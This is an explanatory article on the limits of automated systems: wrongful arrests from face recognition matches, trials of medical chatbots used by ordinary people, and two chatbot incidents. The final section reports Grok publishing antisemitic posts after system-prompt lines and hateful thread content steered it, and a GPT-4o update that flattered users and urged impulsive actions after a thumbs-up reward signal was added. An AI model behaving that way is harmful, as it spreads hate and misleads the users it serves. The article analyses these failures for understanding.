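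The same match could have been harmless if police had treated it as a tip. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026) by Dillon and his lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union says that police had searched a database of licence plate readings, and that the results indicated his cars were not in the county on the days around the incident. Those results would have given an officer following up a tip good reason to move on to someone else, and Dillon might never have heard of the match. Instead, police treated it as an identification, which led to his arrest. The complaint also alleges that the officer's warrant application omitted the plate search, the poor quality of the image and the physical differences between Dillon and the suspect.

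The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which oversees the system across Florida, rejects the claim that it failed to train officers. It told ABC News that results "are never 'matches'" and that an officer must establish grounds for an arrest by independent means. In its view, liability lies solely with whoever arrests a person just for appearing in the results. The office is right about what a search can show. But if the software did put a figure like 93% next to Dillon's face, the display worked against the training, and the display is the responsibility of whoever provides the service. (Jacksonville Beach police declined to comment on the case.)

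### Blurred pictures and old algorithms

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that the accuracy of face recognition depends on the algorithm, the application and the input data. The best algorithms rarely fail on good pictures. In a NIST test in early 2023, an algorithm from the developer Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a mugshot category of 12 million, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

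Mugshots are posed, well lit and taken from the front, but a shop camera may record a face from above and half turned away. A high success rate at finding people who are in the database is also weak evidence of how the system performs when the person isn't in it. NIST counts two kinds of search error separately. A miss is a failure to match the probe image with the same person's photograph in the database, and a false alarm is a match with someone else.

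According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, misses depend strongly on image quality. A miss hampers the investigation because the offender escapes notice, and it can also harm a stranger, depending on the threshold. NIST (2021) distinguishes searches for investigation, which set the threshold at zero, from searches for identification, which set it higher. With a threshold of zero, the software returns its best candidates however weak they are, so if a blurred picture makes the model miss the offender, a stranger appears first on the list. With a high threshold, the same picture is more likely to produce an empty list.

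A poor image searched with a low match threshold can give an investigator a list of people, none of whom is the person in the image. Either may be tolerable alone. An investigator with a good image may want the long list that a low threshold produces, and one with a poor image can accept the empty list that a higher threshold may return.

Most of the algorithms in the 2019 study were also more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. The Security Industry Association, an industry group, replies in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that NIST found the differences "undetectable" in the most accurate algorithms. It adds that search algorithms from six suppliers showed no detectable difference in false positives. The two findings are compatible because the association is describing only the best algorithms.

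The risk to an affected person depends on which algorithm the police bought and when they last updated it. In slides with results up to 2026, NIST reports "broad durable gains" in accuracy and names the use of legacy algorithms as a risk. A police department can run an old version for years after a better one comes out, and the newest test results then don't apply to its searches.

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the Federation of American Scientists, false positives were more common in stores that mainly served Black and Asian communities. Customers were confronted, searched or banned because of bad matches, and one of those searched was an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. A shop assistant who gets an alert while the customer is at the door has no time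 to look for other evidence, whereas a detective investigating a weeks-old fraud usually does.

### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake ID

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran a face recognition search, which returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. In July, US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), she faced eight felony charges and spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. She could not pay the $100,000 bond there.

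Lipps spent about six months in jail. She left on Christmas Eve, when her lawyer produced bank records that placed her more than 1,200 miles from the crimes. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog.

The choice of search photo may have mattered more than the algorithm. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes the complaint as saying that the investigator searched with the photograph on the fake ID. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) instead attributes the match to a face recognition camera.

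If the fraudster had used a stranger's photograph on the forged card, even a perfect algorithm would have found the stranger. Police therefore needed to compare Lipps with the woman in the banks' surveillance footage. Lipps alleges that the two differ in build, facial features and tattoos.

Lipps is suing the city of Fargo and Lucas Heck, the Fargo detective who requested the warrant, for $10 million. She alleges that Heck went ahead although he knew that she lived in Tennessee, had never been to North Dakota, did not look like the suspect and had no unexplained money. She also alleges that he did not disclose that the match came from the fake ID, or that such results are only leads. According to TechSpot, the lawsuit claims that West Fargo police, who ran the search, considered the result too weak to support charges by itself, and that Fargo police had no policy, training or supervision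 for face recognition. If so, Fargo police had no procedure to make sure that officers who acted on the result understood its limits.

Ratanpal (2026) reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* that the police first denied any wrongdoing. But in March 2026 Dave Zibolski, then the police chief, acknowledged "investigative errors" and said the department should not have used the face recognition tool. He apologised to the community but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still active. The city's lawyers now deny all of her allegations and have asked the court to dismiss the case permanently, according to Electric 94.9.

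The denial and the chief's admission can both be true, since an investigation can contain errors without violating anyone's constitutional rights. The admission supports the view that the fault lay in how people used the result. The rest of her account of what Heck knew and left out remains an allegation.

It is also unclear how much of the six months was due to the match. Part of the delay in Tennessee came from alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter, which the authorities there resolved before sending her north. Someone who could afford the bond would have gone home sooner. These circumstances made the harm worse, but checking her bank records before July would probably have prevented all of it, even with the same picture, model and candidate list.

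### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the Kentucky ruling

Police in Florence, Kentucky, were investigating an attempt to cash a fraudulent cheque when a face recognition search pointed to Alain Vizcay Osorio. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), police arrested him in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution, and a judge has let the suit proceed.

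In November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge, refused to dismiss the suit. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that a person has committed a crime. At this stage of the case, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and had argued that Osorio failed to show such a violation.

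The ruling settles a question of law for this case, but it does not establish what Kilmer did. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit takes the plaintiff's version of the facts as true, so Kilmer can still show that he had other evidence. A federal trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, but a detective elsewhere would now find it harder to argue that nobody could have known a match alone was not enough for an arrest.

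Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he arrived at Osorio. Lipps and Dillon make similar complaints about their warrants. The judge who signs a warrant is supposed to check the police independently, but relies on the officer's account of the evidence. If the officer writes that police have identified the suspect and doesn't mention the face recognition search, the judge has no reason to ask how large the database was or how many other people the search returned.

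A written policy may not be enough to prevent this. Osorio alleges that he was arrested under a department policy that treated face recognition only as a source of leads, while Lipps alleges that Fargo had no policy at all. Two lawsuits cannot show how often policies work, partly because departments where officers followed the rule would not appear in such suits. But a department policy relies on the officer who reads the candidate list to follow it, while a rule about what warrant applications must contain would also let the judge check for compliance. According to ID Tech, a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

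### Why a line-up adds so little

Investigators who want to confirm a match often start by asking a person to judge the resemblance. A detective compares the candidate's photograph with the surveillance image, or a witness picks the candidate out of a line-up of photographs. This adds less evidence than it appears to, because the software selected the candidate for resembling the offender, and the same resemblance is likely to fool a person when the candidate is innocent. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, the two checks have holes in the same place.

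Suppose a candidate found by a search has a one in eleven chance of being the offender, and police then look for confirmation. A witness picks the real offender from a line-up 60% of the time. The witness picks an innocent person 5% of the time if police found that person through a source such as an anonymous tip, but 40% of the time if a face search selected them because they look like the offender. The last row of the table replaces the witness with a record of the candidate's car near the scene. Such a record exists for 60% of offenders and 1% of innocent candidates.

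| Evidence after the first lead | Positive result if guilty | Positive result if innocent | Chance of guilt after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9% |
| Line-up, suspect found by face search | 60% | 40% | 13% |
| Line-up, suspect found by a tip | 60% | 5% | 55% |
| Car near the scene | 60% | 1% | 86% |

The percentages are invented, but the method is general. A positive result multiplies the odds of guilt by the second column divided by the third. For the lookalike in the line-up, that is 60/40 = 1.5, so the odds rise only from 1:10 to 1.5:10. The witness recognises the offender equally well in both line-ups, but the evidence is weaker after a face search because the witness is much more likely to pick an innocent suspect.

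Police could make the line-up fairer by filling it with people who resemble the offender as closely as the suspect does. With six equally similar faces, a witness would pick an innocent suspect at most about one time in six, and the chance that a suspect the witness picked is guilty would be at least 26%. That is higher than 13%, but still far too low to justify an arrest.

Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. In a brief in her case, the ACLU (2024) argues that a witness identification based solely on a face recognition search result is "inherently suggestive". Police also had a way to check the match that did not depend on her face, since surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

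Automation bias, which the hiring experiments measured, can make the problem worse, since a detective who trusts the software may see a likeness that is not there. But even a detective without that bias would find a real likeness convincing. Records unrelated to appearance, such as the bank records that cleared Lipps or the licence plate readings in Dillon's case, are better evidence.

### The case for corroborated searches

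The same arithmetic shows why a match is a good lead despite being poor proof. A search that narrows ten million people to eleven is very useful, even if ten of the eleven are innocent. One independent record, such as the car in the invented example, can then raise the chance that a particular candidate is the person police are looking for from 9% to 86%, and an alibi can rule a candidate out. Without the search, police might have no suspect, or only a witness's description that would fit thousands of people.

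Supporters of face recognition often agree with its critics that a match alone should not justify an arrest. A model policy for Kentucky police from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) credits the technology with improving investigations and public safety. It also states that the process does not by itself establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest or a search warrant. The Pinellas sheriff takes the same position. Supporters and critics disagree mostly about whether officers keep to that limit when no one enforces it.

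Police also have their own reasons to corroborate and disclose a match, because mishandling one can put a prosecution at risk. In Cleveland, a face recognition search produced "multiple photos of multiple people", according to the ACLU of Ohio, and police focused on one of them, a man named Tolbert. They obtained a warrant for his home without telling the judge about the face recognition search. They found evidence there, and prosecutors charged Tolbert with murder. The lead may have been good, but the trial judge excluded the evidence because the warrant was invalid. Prosecutors appealed.

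Even when police handle a lead properly, a detective may have to look into the movements or finances of ten innocent people to find the one guilty person. That intrusion seems reasonable in a murder case but questionable for a bad cheque. A more accurate model would reduce it by shortening the list of possible matches.

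## Medical chatbots tested with and without patients

A person who asks a chatbot about a symptom chooses the words, much as a detective who runs a face search chooses the picture. The person typing is usually also the one a mistake would hurt. They may not know which of their symptoms matter, and the model has only what they type.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared three language models working alone with the same models used by ordinary people. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. People without a chatbot did better than those using one.

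### Ten scenarios and two questions

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, from a cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Each scenario gave the symptoms, some medical history and details of the patient's life, many of them irrelevant. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group used the chatbot GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

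Participants answered two questions as if the symptoms were their own. They first chose the service they needed from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance. An answer was correct only if it matched the one the three doctors had agreed on. Participants were then asked to name all the conditions that had influenced this choice. Four other doctors had listed plausible conditions for each scenario, and an answer was correct if it contained at least one of them. Wrong guesses did not count against participants, so a longer list had a better chance of being correct, but they named only 1.33 conditions on average.

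### Where the right answers went missing

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right service alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often in conversations with users than when tested alone. This gap may slightly overstate the problem, because the researchers asked directly for conditions when testing the models alone, whereas a user who asked only whether to go to hospital could get good advice without a diagnosis. The drop from the conversation to the user's final answer was larger, at 34 points or more.

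In the second step, users had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were on the list, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Users often dropped correct suggestions, whereas recruiters in the hiring experiment accepted too many of the software's recommendations. This is understandable, since about two in three of the chatbots' suggestions were wrong. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant ones. The differences between the three models were small.

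The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. That means no more than about 48% of the control group named one, so most of them also failed. The trial doesn't show why the control group did better. It may be because a web page about a single condition lets readers compare its symptoms with their own, while a chatbot may name several conditions in passing.

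The chatbots made people worse at naming the condition, but chatbot users and the control group did not differ significantly in their choice of service. About 43% of participants chose the correct service, compared with 20% for random guessing. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

Choosing the right service probably matters more than identifying the condition, since someone who goes to hospital for the wrong reason still sees a doctor. The conversation also accounts for less of the failure here, because the models alone chose the right service in only 56.3% of cases. A user who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would still have been wrong about 44% of the time.

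### What people typed and what came back

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One user with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that could have pointed to gallstones.

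The same problem occurs outside studies in which people act out someone else's illness. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of a large collection of real health conversations with chatbots, found that users may unintentionally leave out context and that the answers can then mislead them.

In the trial's best-known example, two people described the haemorrhage scenario to GPT-4o in similar words and got opposite advice. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), one reply suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room, while the other told the user to go to the emergency room. Bean said that very small changes in wording make very big differences.

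Only the second user wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a warning sign of this kind of bleed, so there was a reason to answer the two messages differently, although the example is usually taken to show that the model was inconsistent. The model's mistake was to reassure the first user without asking how the headache began. Even without that detail, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light called for more caution, and GPT-4o's reply to the second user linked those symptoms to meningitis.

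The models also made errors that had little to do with what users left out. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused too much on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a participant in Britain. But some users coped well with mistakes. One person given the kidney stone scenario guided Llama 3 from a misreading to the right conclusion.

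### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues picked 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. These scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when they used the same model for the same condition. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored under 20%.

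An exam question supplies the relevant facts, often in medical language, and offers a short list of answers, so it tests only whether a model can get from the facts to a diagnosis. In the trial, the model also had to get the facts from someone who didn't know which ones mattered, and then explain the result well enough for that person to use it.

Simulated patients are meant to fill this gap. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, gave it a scenario and told it to use simple language and consult one of the three chatbots. Over 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants.

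The simulated patients also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard. When they did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only 2 to 3 points better at choosing a service and no better at naming a condition. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one.

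A likely reason is that GPT-4o reads the whole scenario accurately every time and describes it in much the same way. It also has medical knowledge, even when it is instructed to pretend otherwise. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) gives developers a way to check for such problems by comparing simulated users with about 1,000 real conversations on health and other subjects.

### Whether the users were at fault

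The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes a two-way breakdown, in which people didn't know what to tell the chatbot and received a mix of good and bad recommendations. Patients often don't know what to tell a doctor either, so doctors ask questions. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that the models' main weakness is in gathering information. In their view, models have the knowledge to ask about a missing symptom, but their training doesn't encourage them to.

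A much larger experiment supports part of this. For *SymptomAI* (2026), Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to five versions of a chatbot. One let users lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed users before diagnosing them, two with standard questions from medical training and two with questions the model chose. All five then listed possible diagnoses.

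The researchers counted a list as correct if its top five entries included the diagnosis the participant reported getting from a clinician. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led version. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that was not significant. Since the assignment was random and only the model's instructions changed, the lack of questions must have contributed to the errors.

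However, fewer than one in ten participants reported a diagnosis, and some may have reported it wrongly. The study scored the chatbot's list but didn't test which condition users believed they had afterwards, so it provides evidence about the first loss in the trial by Bean and colleagues but almost none about the second.

A rough calculation shows that better questions from the models would not have been enough without better use of their answers. In the trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, and users carried it into their final answers about half the time at most. If better questions had raised the 69% to the 95% that the models managed alone, but users had still kept only half, about 48% of final answers would have been right, which is roughly the most the control group can have achieved. If users had instead recognised every relevant suggestion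 but the models had asked no more questions, the figure would have been 69%, so reaching 95% would have required both improvements. The calculation assumes that better questions would not change how users choose. This may be too pessimistic, because a chatbot with more information might suggest fewer wrong conditions.

The simulated patients did much better than the human participants with the same three models, although some of their success may have come from GPT-4o's own knowledge. So changing either the models or the users could have prevented many of the errors. The models are easier to change, because a provider can give a model new instructions for all its users overnight but can't teach millions of people to describe their symptoms as a doctor would.

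People seem willing to answer the extra questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health concerns with two Google chatbots, without being told which was which. They rated the one that asked for more context as more helpful and relevant than the standard version. These ratings show which chatbot people preferred, but not whether its answers were correct.

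### Whether newer models ask

The three models in the 2024 experiments are old, and newer ones might ask better questions without special instructions. In *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested this with 11 more recent models. They rebuilt 500 cases from medical conversations and similar sources, and released each patient's information in up to three stages. At every stage, the tested model wrote a reply, and another model classified the main action the reply recommended: giving more information, self-care, a non-urgent appointment or urgent care.

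In test cases where the patient had not yet given enough information, the models' main response was to ask for more only 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment too early. The instruction also raised the share of correct responses from 47.8% to 73.4% when patients needed a non-urgent appointment, but lowered it from 54.7% to 45.3% when self-care was enough.

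Replies outside the 19.0% could still contain questions. In one example, a user wrote only that they felt dizzy. The reply began with advice to sit down, followed by a dozen emergency signs, and ended with several useful questions that a dizzy person might never reach. The researchers also cut replies off at about 225 words, which may have removed some questions. This limit may have affected 14.3% of replies without the instruction and 4.0% with it, so part of the improvement may be due to shorter replies.

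In a smaller study for *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested whether chatbots ask questions before giving advice. They wrote scripts for four patients who begin with a vague or misleading complaint, and in July 2026 they ran each script once on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nine of the 12 first replies gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. None did so when the researchers told the models to ask questions first.

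But a model that asks questions first may still not ask the right ones. One scripted patient was vomiting and suspected food poisoning, but had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be life-threatening. None of the three models initially asked about long-term illness or medication, and only one did so with the new instruction.

### A test that ruled out questions

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well it did triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. They tested it that month on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), the chatbot told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Recommending less urgent care than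 someone needs is called under-triage.

All 64 responses came from four descriptions of just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses.

The variations also showed that a stray detail could change the output. In borderline cases, the recommendation changed 13.3% of the time when the patient added a misleading comment, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious, and 3.3% of the time otherwise. Nearly all the recommendations after such comments stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable. In a more worrying case, a patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The chatbot displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 variations without laboratory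 results, but in none of the 16 that included normal results, even though those results had no bearing on the risk of suicide.

No patients took part, and the chatbot had to choose one of four letters without asking questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues reran the cases on six other models and varied the format. The table shows the results for the same four emergency descriptions.

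| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One of four letters | 20.8% |

The patient's wording raised under-triage by about 4 points when the model answered with a letter, but by about 15 when it answered freely. The samples are small, with at most 48 responses in each row.

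The free-text errors were also milder than the label suggests. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, a typical reply told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. This counted as under-triage because the main recommendation was a same-day visit. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text replies similarly depended on something the patient still had to check or report. A test without users can't show how many people would own a ketone meter and read to the end, for whom such a reply could be good advice, or how many would stop at the first line, for whom it could be poor advice.

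So the 51.6% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails real people in an emergency. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not show that it is safe, since they never tested the product itself. Each format also produced a new reply, so they could not fully separate a change in the advice from a change in scoring. In an earlier version of their paper, they blamed the format rather than the models' capability, a claim they have since narrowed. In their first set of experiments, the effect had gone the other way. On an asthma case, three models recommended emergency care at most 24% of the time when answering by letter and every time in free text.

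The two teams also disagree about how results would differ with real patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect no improvement, because patients leave out symptoms that the written cases included. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that patients can also answer questions, and suggest tests that give scripted answers to the model's questions. Both could be right, depending on whether the model asks about a missing symptom.

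### A newer chatbot in a clinic

Studies with real patients have begun, but they don't yet repeat the 2024 comparison using current models. The Fitbit experiment used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already old when the results came out. In another Google study, 98 patients at a clinic in Boston described their symptoms to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Its suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

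Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, although in up to six conversations they stepped in to correct or add something. Without a control group, the study can't show whether patients would have done as well with a search engine or a paper questionnaire. Sivanathan and colleagues add that clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and that patients could take part only if they had a single main complaint. Someone with a sudden, severe headache would have gone to hospital without using the chatbot.

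## Two chatbots changed by instructions and by user feedback

Patients in the medical trial often left important details out of their messages. A chatbot's input can also contain text that its user didn't write, such as the provider's instructions and other people's posts. Users' reactions to its replies may later become training data. In July 2025, instructions and posts led Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to publish antisemitic messages. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered people. OpenAI partly blamed user feedback.

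### Sixteen hours on X

Grok replies in public to people who mention it on the social network X. On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. On Sunday evening, xAI added several lines to Grok's published instructions, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. The additions included instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

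By Tuesday Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a thread in which Grok linked a woman in an old video to an apparently unrelated X account, accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in recent floods, and drew attention to the account's Jewish-sounding surname. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok named Hitler. According to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness that day and stopped Grok's text replies.

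Late on Friday 11 July, xAI apologised. It said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, an update to code upstream of Grok had brought back some old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use, and that the update was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the explanation at length. NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes xAI as writing that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

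### How instructions and posts become input

A language model receives a text and predicts what should come next. In a chatbot, that text usually begins with the system prompt, the provider's standing instructions. The software then adds the conversation so far, any posts or web pages it has retrieved, and the user's latest message. Training teaches the model to follow the system prompt and to treat retrieved posts as material to discuss, but both arrive as text, and the model can confuse them. Changing the system prompt can alter a chatbot's behaviour quickly without a full update (Fortune, 2025).

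xAI looked for the harmful instructions through ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. It blamed three lines. One told Grok to tell it "like it is" without fear of offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. Together, xAI found, these lines made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

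An instruction to match the tone of a thread does little harm when people are discussing gardening, but on 8 July neo-Nazi accounts were goading Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. The instruction and the posts were much more dangerous together than either was alone. Grok's replies also became part of the thread, so one hateful reply could make the next more likely.

Something similar happened through web search in Grok 4, the version that followed. According to xAI's explanation of the fault, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". An earlier output had become an input without anybody retraining the model. xAI responded by adding another instruction that told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

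### Whether the model was at fault

xAI's statement is plausible as an account of what changed. If the same model was running on Monday and Tuesday, something else must explain the difference between the two days. But a factor can contribute to a harm without having changed. To find out whether the model contributed, someone would have to give a different model the same instructions and the same threads.

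Nobody appears to have published that experiment, and outsiders would struggle to do it because the exact input isn't public. Willison noticed that the line about telling it like it is was missing from the prompt history xAI had published.

Tests of the instructions give xAI some support. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, more than half of the answers had moved to the right by 11 July. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. A business version that runs without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The instructions clearly affected Grok's politics, but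 the test doesn't show whether ChatGPT or Gemini would have praised Hitler under the instructions of 8 July.

Other evidence suggests that the choice of model matters. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, tested six chatbots between August and October 2025 on how well they detected and countered antisemitic and extremist content. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports large differences across more than 25,000 interactions. Anthropic's Claude scored 80 out of 100 and Grok scored lowest, at 21, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots*. These results are only indirect evidence about Grok in July, because the tests took place after xAI had changed the instructions, and because a chatbot that fails to refute a conspiracy theory in a document summary would not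 necessarily volunteer praise for Hitler.

I find xAI's own explanation more telling than either test.

It concedes that the three lines steered Grok to ignore its "core values" to be engaging. Whether a request to be engaging can do that depends partly on how firmly training has fixed those values. A model that refused to praise Hitler in any tone would have replied blandly to the same input. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that such models learn from unfiltered online data and don't precisely understand their system prompts. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) likewise concluded that both Grok's training and the material it aggregates probably played a role. The model very likely contributed, but nobody can yet tell how much.

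It is also unclear which instructions mattered. Early reports blamed Sunday's line about political incorrectness, whereas xAI blamed the old lines that returned about 31 hours later. The trouble was worst on Tuesday, which fits xAI's account better. On 15 July, xAI also restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, which it probably wouldn't have done if it thought that permission was the main cause. But Sunday's line may have made the effect of the old ones worse. xAI removed it on the same day that it shut off Grok's replies, so the end of the posts doesn't show whether that line contributed.

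xAI would still have been responsible for the instructions even if the model had played no part. In May 2025 Grok had repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Two such failures in two months point to weak checks on who could change the instructions and on the changes themselves before they went live.

Users contributed too. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", although Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. Matsumoto and Ema had cited an early example of such misuse under the heading "proper use". In 2016, Twitter users baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into making racist and antisemitic statements less than 24 hours after its release, and Microsoft took it down.

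xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. It also said that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts on X. A filter of that kind can work whether the fault lies in the model, the instructions or the thread, while removing three lines only prevents those lines from doing harm again. The problem did return in another form. France opened an investigation in November 2025 after Grok produced Holocaust denial in French, according to The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* (2026).

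### An update that flattered people

OpenAI's incident began with a change to the model itself, an update to GPT-4o that the company released over 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen that the model was too sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

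To build such a model, OpenAI first trains a base model on examples of good replies. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, among other things. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

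An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose someone wants to quit a secure job to sell an unpromising gadget, and the model can write a candid reply or a flattering one. The total reward is a weighted average of the two scores.

| Reply | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total, 20% weight on thumbs | Total, 40% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
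| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

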